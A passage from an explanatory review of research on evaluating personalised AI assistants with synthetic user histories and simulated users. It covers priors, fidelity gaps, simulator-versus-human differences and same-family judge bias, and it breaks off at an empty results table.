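Once confidence passes 0.8, the candidate becomes a rule, for example to keep brightness at 200 or more during videos. A conflicting override subtracts 0.5 from the candidate's confidence, which keeps one-off changes from becoming rules.

To score the assistant, the researchers needed to know what each user would want in 144 situations. They estimated that a real person would need 15 minutes per situation, or 36 hours in total. (The paper gives 180 hours per user, which is the total for all five users.) They had GPT-5.4 write the target settings instead. GPT-5.4 was not among the eight models they tested for running the assistant. They also left power saving, the assistant's goal, out of GPT-5.4's prompt so that it wouldn't bias the targets.

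The assistant's accuracy against these targets was 81.7% with the learned rules and 71.4% without them. The student and the commuter gained most in estimated user experience, because their preferences were furthest from the model's defaults. The same five descriptions shaped both the overrides and the targets, so the result shows that the assistant can recover an invented user's preferences within a week, but not whether any of those profiles would help a real person.

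Feng and colleagues also had ten people use the assistant on their own phones for 14 days. The participants reversed 25.7% of its adjustments on the first day and 4.9% on the last. The assistant was learning from their overrides, so the drop is evidence about learning from real feedback rather than about starting from synthetic logs.

The simulations give some idea of how a wrong profile would affect a user. When the researchers changed an invented user's preferences on day 5, the old rules stayed active until new ones formed, which took 3 to 6 days. A power user who received the student's profile would probably face a similar delay. Until then, they could restore the brightness for the current session, but the screen would dim again in the next one.

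### How a wrong start persists

The delay depends on how much weight the assistant gives the synthetic data. Suppose the email assistant has to estimate how often a user will accept a reminder, and Dana accepted 8 out of 10 in the synthetic log. Researchers can represent this as a prior, the assistant's estimate before it has real data. A common prior for an uncertain rate is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act like counts of past acceptances and refusals. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) applies the same method to new comments in a live recommender, using a language model to derive the starting values from each comment's text.

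The estimated probability that the user accepts a reminder is a / (a + b), so Beta(8, 2) starts at 0.8. Each real acceptance adds 1 to a and each refusal adds 1 to b. If a real user accepts 3 of the first 10 reminders, the result is Beta(11, 9), and the estimate is 11/20 = 0.55. The assistant therefore still rates acceptance of the next reminder as more likely than refusal, although the user has refused 7 of the 10.

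Beta(1.6, 0.4) also starts at 0.8 but counts as 2 past responses instead of 10. After the same 10 reminders, the estimate is 4.6/12 = 0.38, much closer to the user's observed rate of 0.30.

In general, if the prior has mean m₀ and counts as n₀ responses, and the user accepts k of n reminders, then

estimate = (n₀m₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose the assistant sends reminders as long as the estimate is above 0.5, and the user's true acceptance rate is 0.3. Replacing k with its expected value, 0.3n, and setting the estimate to 0.5 gives n = 1.5n₀. The assistant would therefore send about 15 reminders before stopping if it started from Beta(8, 2), and about 3 if it started from Beta(1.6, 0.4). GIDEA's participants were overly responsive, which suggests that starting estimates from synthetic logs are likely to be too high.

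An error in the other direction could last longer. If Dana had accepted only 2 of 10, the assistant would start at 0.2 and never offer a reminder. A real user who likes reminders would then have none to accept, and the estimate would stay at 0.2 even under a weak prior. The assistant therefore needs to offer an occasional reminder anyway. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) constructs a simple two-option case in which misleading starting data makes a learning system perform worse than one that ignores the data.

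### How much weight to give the log

The number of relevant entries in the log is a poor choice for n₀, because a language model can write 100 entries about Dana's reminders almost as easily as 10. All 100 entries come from the same invented person, so the longer log contains no more information about the real user. Yet with a Beta(80, 20) prior, the estimate would still be 0.75 after the real user's ten responses.

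The weight should depend on how closely invented users match real ones. The standard deviation of a Beta distribution is √(m₀(1 − m₀)/(n₀ + 1)), which is about 0.12 for Beta(8, 2) and 0.23 for Beta(1.6, 0.4). Choosing Beta(8, 2) therefore means assuming that most real users accept reminders at a rate within about 0.12 of Dana's. Researchers without data to support that assumption should choose the weaker prior. A small pilot with real users would show how much their acceptance rates tend to differ from those of invented users.

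A language model's own estimates of its uncertainty seem unreliable. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) had a model estimate people's preferences directly, without writing a log first, such as how much a Swiss rail traveller would pay to save an hour. They converted the estimates into priors and tested them on seven datasets of real people's choices. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, these priors improved prediction accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformed prior. But when the researchers asked the model for a plausible range around each estimate, the ranges were so narrow that they had to widen them about 16-fold, so they set the uncertainty themselves instead.

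Arcanjo and colleagues also found that they would have to survey between about 6 and 40 real people, depending on the dataset, to get an equally good prior. They compared the priors using a measure that penalises confident errors. On most datasets, the prior was almost as good when the model was given only the task and no information about the individual. This favours population bootstrapping over single-profile bootstrapping, because the model mostly supplied information about travellers or car buyers in general.

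Work on other kinds of system supports the same conclusion. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which concerns routing requests between language models, treats a prior worth about 10 observations as a weak influence and warns that one worth about 1,000 can do harm if it ranks the models wrongly. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) weights a model's predictions according to how well calibrated they prove to be. An email assistant could similarly reduce n₀ whenever Dana's log predicted a participant's choices badly.

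Population training stores what the assistant learned from the invented users in its weights, so there is no n₀ to reduce. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, real feedback can steer the assistant away from that starting point, but the effect fades when feedback stops. If a user rarely comments, the assistant will drift back to the preferences of the invented population.

### Asking the real user instead

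Researchers can also learn about the real user before the session starts. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tested this for screens that a language model designs on request. A new user spends 2 to 3 minutes comparing eight pairs of screens, and the system uses the answers to choose among designs for later requests.

Eight answers are enough to be useful only because the system already has data from other people. Twenty participants had each judged the same 600 pairs, which took them 2.5 to 4 hours apiece. The system represents a new user as a weighted mixture of these 20 and starts with equal weights. After each comparison, it raises the weight of the earlier participants who would probably have given the same answer:

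new weight ∝ old weight × probability that this participant would give the answer

It then picks the next pair so that the answer should reveal as much as possible about whom the new user resembles.

In a test that treated each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user, the system predicted 61.12% of choices correctly before that user made any comparisons and 62.05% after eight. A general evaluator of screen designs, with no data from these participants, predicted 56.46% correctly. Most of the improvement over the general evaluator came from the other participants' judgments, and the new user's eight answers added less than one percentage point.

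The system did better in a live study with 12 new users, who preferred its choice of screen in 60.35% of comparisons with the alternatives. A language model that chose from the same designs using each user's own written description of their taste won 50.9%. Peng and colleagues suggest that some preferences are hard to put into words and only show up when people face a concrete choice. But they didn't test a version that used the 20 earlier participants' judgments without the eight comparisons, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

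In the email study, eight comparisons would take about 3 of each participant's 60 minutes. The assistant could show two replies to the same client or two times for the same call, and it would learn the participant's own preferences. Eight answers would reveal only a little, because they allow two or three each about mornings, clients and colleagues, and the researchers have no data from earlier participants to add to them. They would also give the assistant no six-week history, so a study of whether it can find a preference in a long log would still need a separate source for that log.

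## How generated preferences differ from real ones

The harm Dana's history does in the email study depends on how closely she resembles the people who inherit it. Fidelity means how closely synthetic logs match real ones on stated, measurable properties. The property should be named because a log can match real ones on session length, for example, but not on the user's tastes.

### Three levels of fidelity

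Researchers can check how realistic the data is in single messages, in one simulated user over time, or in a whole simulated population. A message is realistic if a real person might have written it. A simulated user is realistic if their messages and choices fit together over weeks as a real person's would. A simulated population is realistic if its users vary as much as real ones do, with the same habits in the same proportions.

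Data can be realistic at one level without being realistic at the others. If researchers assembled Dana's log from messages by 100 different real people, every message would be genuine, but Dana would have no stable habits. If a model wrote 20 believable histories and all 20 users hated early meetings, each user would be coherent, but the group would not represent a real population. And a set of users could have realistic habits in the right proportions while all their messages were written in the style of a press release.

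Checks on published logs mostly cover individual messages and conversations. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a set of synthetic histories in which users' preferences change, annotators checked 4,235 items and judged the flow of conversation realistic 99.7% of the time. This does not show whether the users as a group resemble real ones. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that annotators for PersonaAtlas also rated how much explicit evidence of the user's preferences each message contained. A high rating confirms that the model expressed the planted preference, but a log whose users state their preferences more openly than real people do would also get one.

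In *Beyond Individual Personas*, Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) show that a synthetic collection can have the wrong mix of users even when each dialogue is fluent and true to its persona. It may contain too many users who like to explore and too few who give a brief order and leave. They labelled 12 behaviours in each dialogue and compared synthetic collections with reference ones using Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. The best of seven existing generators averaged 0.234. Generating each type of user in proportion to its share of the reference data lowered this to 0.177, so about three-quarters of the mismatch remained.

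The opposite failure occurs in surveys that language models answer on behalf of invented people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treats each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point and measures how far each real person is from the nearest generated one. A score of 1 means that the generated respondents come as close as a second sample of real people would. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey. Adjusting the generated answers so that each question had the same distribution as in the human data lowered the scores only to between 1.13 and 1.15, because the models still combined answers in ways that left some real people without a close match. A set of logs could likewise have the right share of users who avoid early meetings and the right share who write brief emails, but the wrong share who do both.

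### Six suspected faults

Researchers suspect synthetic logs of six faults in particular. The evidence for them is uneven, and only three have any direct evidence from logs.

| Suspected fault | How it would look in Dana's log | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too openly stated | She announces her rule about mornings | Direct, but without a rate |
| Unchanging | Her interests and habits never shift in six weeks | Direct, from one comparison of unlike data |
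| Free of irrelevant activity | Nearly every message bears on a planted habit | Direct, from real conversations |
| Too extreme | She refuses every early meeting, however urgent | None from logs; live simulated users are too mild |
| Stereotyped by persona | She likes whatever project managers are supposed to like | None from logs; indirect from surveys and simulated users |
| Too consistent | She never makes an unexplained exception | No measured comparison of logs; indirect from people who answered twice |

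**Synthetic users may state their preferences too openly.** Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the *AlpsBench* benchmark from 2,500 real dialogues in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that synthetic dialogues are too explicit and too similar to one another, citing side-by-side examples and a chart of conversational diversity. They don't report how often users in each kind of dialogue state a preference outright, and it would be hard to calculate that rate from their benchmark because they kept only users who had revealed at least one preference implicitly. The claim about explicitness is plausible, given that the PersonaGym user quoted earlier announces being risk-averse, but the size of the difference is unknown.

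**Unchanging.** Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, compared three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou with the synthetic histories in LoCoMo. They had a language model assign each interaction to an interest category, then measured how much the categories changed from one day to the next:

drift = 1 − (categories present on both days / categories present on either day)

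Real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic users 0.17. This is roughly equivalent to real users keeping three of eight categories from one day to the next and synthetic users keeping five of six.

This is the most direct comparison of real and synthetic logs over time, but its conclusions about preferences are overstated. LoCoMo contains conversations, whereas Kuaishou users watch, search and shop, and the platform chooses much of what they see. Someone who watches cooking videos on Monday and football on Tuesday may have liked both for years. The result shows that synthetic users' activity varies too little, but only suggests that their preferences do.

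Kim and colleagues, Song and colleagues and *HorizonBench* all deliberately add preference changes. This is useful even if nobody knows how often real users' preferences change, because it exposes mistakes that would not appear if preferences stayed fixed. Behnam and colleagues report that all 25 models tested on *HorizonBench* disproportionately picked the user's old preference after it had changed.

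Generated histories can leave out irrelevant activity. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes test histories of about 32,000 tokens that consist entirely of interactions relevant to the persona. In a random sample of messages that people sent to an AI companion, Behnam and colleagues found that only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread, and three of the ten people contributed no such messages. When a message did depend on the past, the oldest message it depended on was typically more than 2,000 messages back. The two sources measure different things: how much of the past concerns the persona, and how often a new message depends on the past. Even so, real users clearly give an assistant far more occasions when it should not use their history.

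If every request in a log depends on a planted habit, researchers can't tell whether an assistant brings up the past when it shouldn't. Behnam and colleagues tested for this fault with messages that needed no earlier context. Replies never drew on the past when the prompt contained no history, but 60.8% did when the prompt included ten earlier messages chosen without regard to relevance. In the email study, an assistant with this fault might mention Dana's dislike of mornings when a participant only wants a typo corrected.

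It's less clear that irrelevant material makes preferences harder to infer. Guo and colleagues found that scores fell as they added it. But *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark of preferences that users reveal only implicitly, reports that cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations didn't significantly improve accuracy. It attributes this to models struggling to interpret subtle hints even when they have found them. Removing irrelevant material probably inflates an assistant's scores most when the hints are easy to interpret.

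### How live simulated users differ from people

Most evidence about the other faults comes from live simulated users. The study with the most human participants is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). ("Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the gap between simulation and reality.) The study used τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. The study had 451 people play the customer instead, across 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

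They compared behaviour on four dimensions: communication style, how much information the customer gives per turn, how the customer seeks or offers clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each dimension combines several measures, and each measure gets a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns (M) and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs (H), so GPT-4o's politeness score would be 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

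The overall index averages the scores for the four dimensions and two others. One measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, and the other measures whether the model rates conversations as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. About two-fifths of the gap comes from communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

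When GPT-4o simulated users, only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. It also changed strategy more than twice as often as people did, when a person might instead have complained and repeated the demand. These habits seem to make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but other measures got worse, so its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tested.

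This is only indirect evidence about long personal histories. The participants were role-playing goals they had been given, such as changing a flight, so we learn little about people's own preferences even from the human data. Each conversation covered one errand, so habits had no time to form, lapse or change, and Zhou and colleagues call for tests on longer interactions. The measures also mostly describe how customers talk. Excess politeness probably also appears in logs made by running a simulated user, as Kim and colleagues did for CUPID, but it has no obvious counterpart in PersonaTrail's clicks.

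### Measuring the gap across a population

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the whole range of behaviour instead of average rates. They extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, and gave that goal to 24 simulators. A language model then described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation. The descriptions covered six facets: requests, responses, background information, communication style, and two standard classifications of what an utterance does, such as informing or confirming.

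The researchers turned the descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, then the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

A cluster with 10% of the real conversations and only 1% of the simulated ones adds about 0.23 to the sum, using natural logarithms. A high total therefore means that the simulator misses things that real users do. Swapping P and Q gives the backward divergence, which is high when the simulator does things that real users rarely do. JS divergence is sensitive to both problems.

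For coding, the JS divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028, while the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. For writing, the corresponding figures were 0.020 and 0.466. UserLM-8b, a small model, did better on writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. On coding, the users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected solutions and asked for alternatives in the way real users do, but they did not reproduce terse, businesslike and commanding users, and they added greetings and thanks that real users seldom use.

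The clusters seem to capture behaviour. Fifteen people each saw sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time. But some of the gap between simulated and real users may come from the assistants they talked to. The simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and the WildChat users to earlier models, so the two groups probably had different things to complain about. The two sets of real users don't differ in this way, so the low divergence between them is a slightly harsh standard for the simulators.

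Using several models to generate logs helps only if the models behave differently. Splitting the coding conversations between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, but adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B-it raised the divergence compared with gemma-4-31B-it alone. Many simulators resembled one another closely, so a team that generates half its logs with a second model may get little extra variety.

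Live simulated users tend to be less extreme and more positive than real ones. Chen and colleagues asked models to predict what Kuaishou users would do next. The real users liked, shared, bought or otherwise responded positively in fewer than 10% of cases, and the simulators overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. In customer-service chats, real users often expressed strong negative emotion, while simulated users stayed neutral or cheerful. A preference that researchers plant in a synthetic log could still be too extreme, since they tend to write it as a rule ("nothing before ten"), while a real user may have only a mild leaning. But no study seems to have compared the strength of preferences in real and synthetic logs.

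### Training on real and synthetic responses

A narrow range of behaviour also makes synthetic data easier to learn from, which can be misleading. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month spent trying to use synthetic data for HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains models to simulate users. They asked a model to comment on a Reddit post about whether politics and social media are ruining people's lives. The model gave a balanced answer when the prompt was basic. A more elaborate prompt made it take a side, but it gave much the same reasons each time. Real commenters also mocked the post, wrote emotionally about their own views, or analysed why Reddit had become so political.

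Researchers trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement-learning method and computing power. The reward measured how similar the model's response was to the reference response. It rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data. A team that looked only at the synthetic results would have concluded that the method worked.

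To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable the responses were to Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither dataset. GPT-4o-mini's responses were about as predictable as Qwen3-8B's own, while human responses were less predictable and much more varied. They conclude that training on synthetic text teaches a model to stay within a range that language models already share. The reward also compares each output with a single real comment, so if 50 people would answer a post in 50 ways, even a perfect simulator would usually fail to match the reference. The flat reward therefore shows that real responses are harder to predict, but it doesn't show that a model can learn nothing useful from them.

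### Right for the group, wrong for the person

**Stereotyped by persona.** A model given only Dana's job may generate preferences that are stereotypical of project managers. The histories in *From Preference Data to Personalization* include preferences labelled as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral so that researchers can control for this, but the labels don't show what mix real people would have. Behnam and colleagues cite a measurement in which demographics explained only 1.5% of the variance in how people respond, which suggests that a generator should rely on demographics very little.

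Models fail to match real survey respondents in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko found that Llama 3.3 70B kept close to typical respondents on the World Values Survey and left unusual ones without a match. On a US election survey, Qwen3.5-9B produced some respondents who were unusually far from any real person. Chen and colleagues measured the ratio of variation in each user's behaviour over time to differences between users. It was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones, who were much less distinct from one another. Many simulated users resemble a general average more than a caricature of their persona, so "stereotyped" may be the wrong word for them.

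Giving a model much more information about a person helps less than one might expect. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Wang and Siu (2026) recruited 51 people who work with documents and interviewed each about their work, recording about 43 minutes of speech per person. They then used GPT-4o as an agent representing each participant, with access to a searchable transcript of that person's interview. Participants and agents evaluated four proposed AI tools, including one that turns documents into interactive audio, and the participants repeated the evaluation three days later.

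The agents gave exactly the same rating as their own participant 30.0% of the time. An agent with no information about the participant did so 25.6% of the time, and Wang and Siu found no significant difference between the types of agent. Participants repeated their own earlier rating only 44.6% of the time, so perfect agreement was unrealistic, but the agents also fell well short of 44.6%.

The agents did better as a group. Wang and Siu used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the seven-point questions, the agents' ratings were 0.227 points from the participants' first ratings, while the participants' own second ratings were 0.175 points away. The agents matched the participants less closely on whether they would recommend the tool, at 0.487 against 0.211. About 30% of participants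 flatly rejected the audio tool, but only one agent was comparably sceptical, a difference that the averages did not show.

A match at group level may be good enough to decide which of four ideas to develop first, but it's much less useful for a personalised assistant, which has to serve one person at a time. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-235B predict each user's actions from that user's own history, it scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With another real user's history it scored 0.49, no better than the 0.52 it scored with no history.

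### Why consistency flatters an assistant

Synthetic users are often too consistent, following their preferences without exception because researchers filter out the sessions that don't fit, as Yang and colleagues did for PersonaTrail. Nobody seems to have measured how often real users follow the same preferences in their logs. The closest evidence here is that Wang and Siu's participants changed more than half of their ratings within three days. Many of those changes may have been by a single point, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often people go against their preferences.

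The effect on an assistant is easy to calculate. Suppose Dana prefers to avoid meetings before ten, and the assistant has seen five invitations to early meetings. It counts how many she moved and how many she kept, and assumes that the majority shows what she prefers. If she follows her preference with probability p each time, independently of the other occasions, the assistant gets it right with probability

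10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that Dana follows her preference exactly three, four and five times. If she follows it in 95% of cases, the assistant recovers it 99.9% of the time. If she follows it in 65% of cases, the assistant recovers it 76% of the time, even though the assistant and her underlying preference are the same. At 65%, the assistant would need roughly 100 invitations to be as reliable as it is with five at 95%.

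The assistant has to predict Dana's next choice as well as infer her preference. If it acted on the inferred preference, it would match the consistent Dana's next choice about 95% of the time and the inconsistent Dana's about 58% of the time. Even an assistant that knew the inconsistent Dana's preference for certain would match her next choice only 65% of the time.

Consistency can also hide differences between assistants. If Dana's choices match her preference 95% of the time, the assistant that takes the majority of five choices recovers that preference 99.9% of the time, while a cruder one that copies her most recent choice recovers it 95% of the time, a gap of about 5 percentage points. If her choices match it only 65% of the time, the gap is about 11 points. A study with very consistent users might therefore conclude that careful inference adds little.

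Real exceptions are unlikely to be independent, though this calculation assumes they are. Dana might accept every early meeting in the week before a deadline, and an assistant that saw five invitations from that week would almost always infer the wrong preference. Other exceptions may follow a rule that the assistant hasn't learned yet, such as the one about Ruth. With random exceptions added, a synthetic log would overstate the assistant's performance less, but it wouldn't reproduce either pattern.

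## When the same model writes the log, reads it and judges the result

A synthetic log can also make an assistant look better than it is if related models write the log, run the assistant and judge the result. Suppose the researchers in the email study generate Dana's history with one model, build the assistant on a newer version of it, and use a third version as the LLM judge. All three belong to one model family, meaning the same developer built them, usually with similar data and methods.

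To show that Dana writes briefly to colleagues, the generator may use hints typical of its model family, such as a joke about long emails. An assistant from the same family may detect such a hint more easily than it would a real person's behaviour, such as deleting two paragraphs without comment. A judge from that family may then score the assistant's reply higher because its phrasing and layout resemble the judge's own. If all of this happens, a score of 80% partly measures how similar the models are and overstates how well the assistant would infer a real person's preferences.

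Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call a similar mistake an "inverse crime". Wirgin's *The inverse crime* describes it as using the same theoretical ingredients to create synthetic data and to work backwards from that data.

### Evidence for each step

Text carries a signature of the model family that wrote it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families answer general prompts and measured how well each model predicted the answers. Answers from a model's own family were about twice as predictable per token as answers from other families. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for a translation test. In Aymara and Bemba, which the models write less well, each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even across topics.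 This pattern disappeared in English, so the signature may be fairly weak in a log like Dana's. Neither study covered how models express a planted preference.

It's less clear that an assistant reads a log more easily when a model from its own family wrote it. *HorizonBench* allows a direct test because three models wrote its histories. Claude models scored 4.8 points lower on the questions generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on the rest, and OpenAI models scored 2.6 points lower on those generated by o3. Gemini 3 Flash did better on its own questions, answering 28.9% correctly, compared with 23.6% and 21.2% on the other two sets. The sets were about equally hard for the 25 models on average. But the researchers had already discarded every question that any of five models could answer without the history, and those five came from the same three families. This filter may have removed some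 questions that would have shown a family advantage.

Other benchmarks give similarly mixed results. In *RECON* (2026), which tests agents' memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points higher on cases narrated by its own model family and Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.7 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. *BenchBench* (2026) reports that most model families did slightly better on test questions they had written, while Claude and Qwen3 did worse.

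In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models generally scored higher on maths and language tests they had generated themselves. They traced 67% of the effect in maths and 80% in language to wrong answer keys. A model that made a mistake when writing the key tended to repeat it when taking the test. Language style contributed only 15% and 9% respectively. Researchers who plant a preference write the answer key themselves, so most of this effect should disappear. Some of it could remain if the log is ambiguous. For example, Dana's moved meetings fit several cut-off times, and an assistant related to the generator might choose the intended one simply because it makes the same assumptions.

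The evidence of bias in judges is stronger. Awuni and colleagues had each of their four model families judge pairs of answers from all four. They measured bias by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Simply comparing how often a judge backed its own family and how often it backed the others made Qwen look very biased and Yi look unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Counting a draw as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time when Qwen judged and 54.4% when the others did. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time when Yi judged and 42.1% when the others did. The advantage was about 7.6 points for both families and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 across all four. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect.

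Hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Using another version from the same family as the judge is not enough either. In *CSWBench* (2026), a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated text from two other GPT models about as much as its own, relative to human ratings. However, removing that judge did not change the ranking of the models, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family bias in Llama and Mistral judges.

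Xu and colleagues also tested using one model to both write the test and judge the answers. When an independent metric did the scoring, each of their three models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own translation tests than on the other models' tests. When the model also judged the answers, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. These tests again used languages the models write less well. On English and Korean chat prompts, Xu and colleagues found almost no advantage for Gemini or Claude and an advantage of about 0.2 places for GPT-4.1.

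Training an assistant on synthetic logs can reintroduce the judge's bias even if the assistant and the judge come from different model families. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can overrate a model trained on data from models related to the judge.

So using a related model as the judge probably inflates scores, but it is unclear whether using one as the reader does too. No study seems to have varied the writer, reader and judge together on personal histories.

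### What recovering a planted preference can show

The best defence of these tests is that a planted preference gives them a known answer, which real logs rarely contain. *HorizonBench* makes this point formally by noting that one history can be consistent with several sequences of underlying preferences. Researchers can ask people directly, but that takes weeks of each participant's time. In *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 participants logged their lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 questions about their preferences.

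The inverse crime is sometimes acceptable. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which concerns images of electrical conductivity, calls recovery from same-model data a natural first test, because failure points to a fault in the program. The next step is to generate data with an independent model. Similarly, if an assistant can't find Dana's ten o'clock rule in a log designed to reveal it, there is little reason to expect it to find a similar rule in a real user's log.

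Tests using preferences planted in synthetic logs can show that an assistant recovered, say, 80% of those preferences, but not that it helps users. That also depends on whether real users hold such preferences, reveal them in a form the assistant can find, want it to act on them, and are better off when it does. A high score from an LLM judge doesn't show that the assistant helps users either, because these judges and people often disagree about what is good.

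### Baselines and crossed families

Two extra conditions make a recovery score much easier to interpret. In the no-history baseline, the assistant does the same tasks without the log, which shows how often it succeeds by guessing. In the oracle condition, researchers give it the planted preference outright, which shows how often it succeeds when it has nothing to infer. The share of the possible improvement that the assistant achieves is

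(score with log − score without log) / (oracle score − score without log)

A useful variation is to add the missing information to the log. On 200 *HorizonBench* questions with only the relevant conversations in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the changed preference raised the scores to 49.0% and 69.0%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in inferring the change, though both models still made many mistakes when the log stated it.

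Researchers should also check that tasks can't be solved without the log. An automatic filter can do this, but a strict one distorts the scores. *HorizonBench* kept only 4,245 of 45,006 candidate questions, and five models had all answered each of the kept questions wrongly without the history. Such a filter favours questions whose most tempting answer is wrong. Even with the full history, ten of the 25 tested models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

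The remaining control is to use different model families for different roles. Feng and colleagues partly did this in PowerLens by excluding the model that wrote the target settings from the test. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) rotates six generators from five providers, caps each at 30% of the documents, and uses another family to extract information from the documents. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write dialogues and a model from a different family label the behaviour in them, and their method still outperformed an earlier generator.

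Rotation stops one family's habits from dominating, but it doesn't measure how much those habits matter. For that, each family has to read logs from both its own family and another. In this example with invented scores, families A and B each write logs and each read both sets:

| | Family A reads | Family B reads |
|---|---|---|
| Family A writes | 82% | 71% |
| Family B writes | 69% | 80% |

Researchers who had only family A's logs would see A beat B by 11 points and might conclude that A is better at inferring preferences. On B's logs, B wins by 11. Both families average 75.5% as readers, so neither is better overall. Same-family pairs average 81% and cross-family pairs 70%, so the family advantage is 11 points. With only 100 preferences in each cell, the standard error of that estimate would be about 4 points, so a test that size could easily miss a smaller advantage.

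*MultivationBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about people's motives, shows why the comparison has to be crossed. Models from the families that helped build the benchmark led the others by 5.88 points, but their lead was no larger on the tasks that a model had written, so they were probably just stronger models.

Suppose that an assistant without any log gets 60% right, because many planted preferences are easy to guess. The log then adds only 10 points for the cross-family pairs, which score 70%. It appears to add 21 points for the same-family pairs, which score 81%, but 11 of those points come from the family advantage. Reporting only the 81% would make the log look far more useful than it was.

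The baseline should cover all four pairs, since related models may also share assumptions about what a project manager would want. If the same-family pairs scored 68% without the log and the cross-family pairs 60%, then 8 of the 11 points would come from guessing and only 3 from reading the log.

The table leaves out the judge. Researchers can use a model from a third family as the judge, or replace the judge with a fixed rule where one is enough, such as checking whether the assistant proposed a time after ten.

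These precautions matter less when every version of an assistant uses the same models. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) found that synthetic questions ranked retrieval settings much as human-labelled ones did, but were unreliable for ranking the models that write the answers. A synthetic log is therefore probably more reliable for comparing two memory systems than for comparing two model families.

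### AdaptArena

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) used most of these controls in a test of agents that operate websites. The researchers invented ten personas, each with one preference in each of 12 categories, such as diet, brand and means of transport. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking played the users on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map. For each preference, the researchers gave the model a task and a statement of the preference, such as "I prefer driving", and recorded its actions, producing 120 histories. Two people who saw a sample of the histories without the stated preferences identified about 86% of the preferences, so recognising the signals did not require a related model.

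The test has 480 tasks that omit the user's preferences. Half depend on one preference and half on two. For example, an agent might have to say how long a journey takes without being told that the user drives. The researchers reviewed every task by hand to confirm that it was ambiguous without the history and solvable once the agent inferred the right preference. Their agent retrieves two recorded sessions, uses GPT-5 nano to infer a preference from the screenshots, and passes the result to the model that operates the website. Automatic checks of the answer or the final page determine whether the agent succeeded.

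| What the agent receives | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
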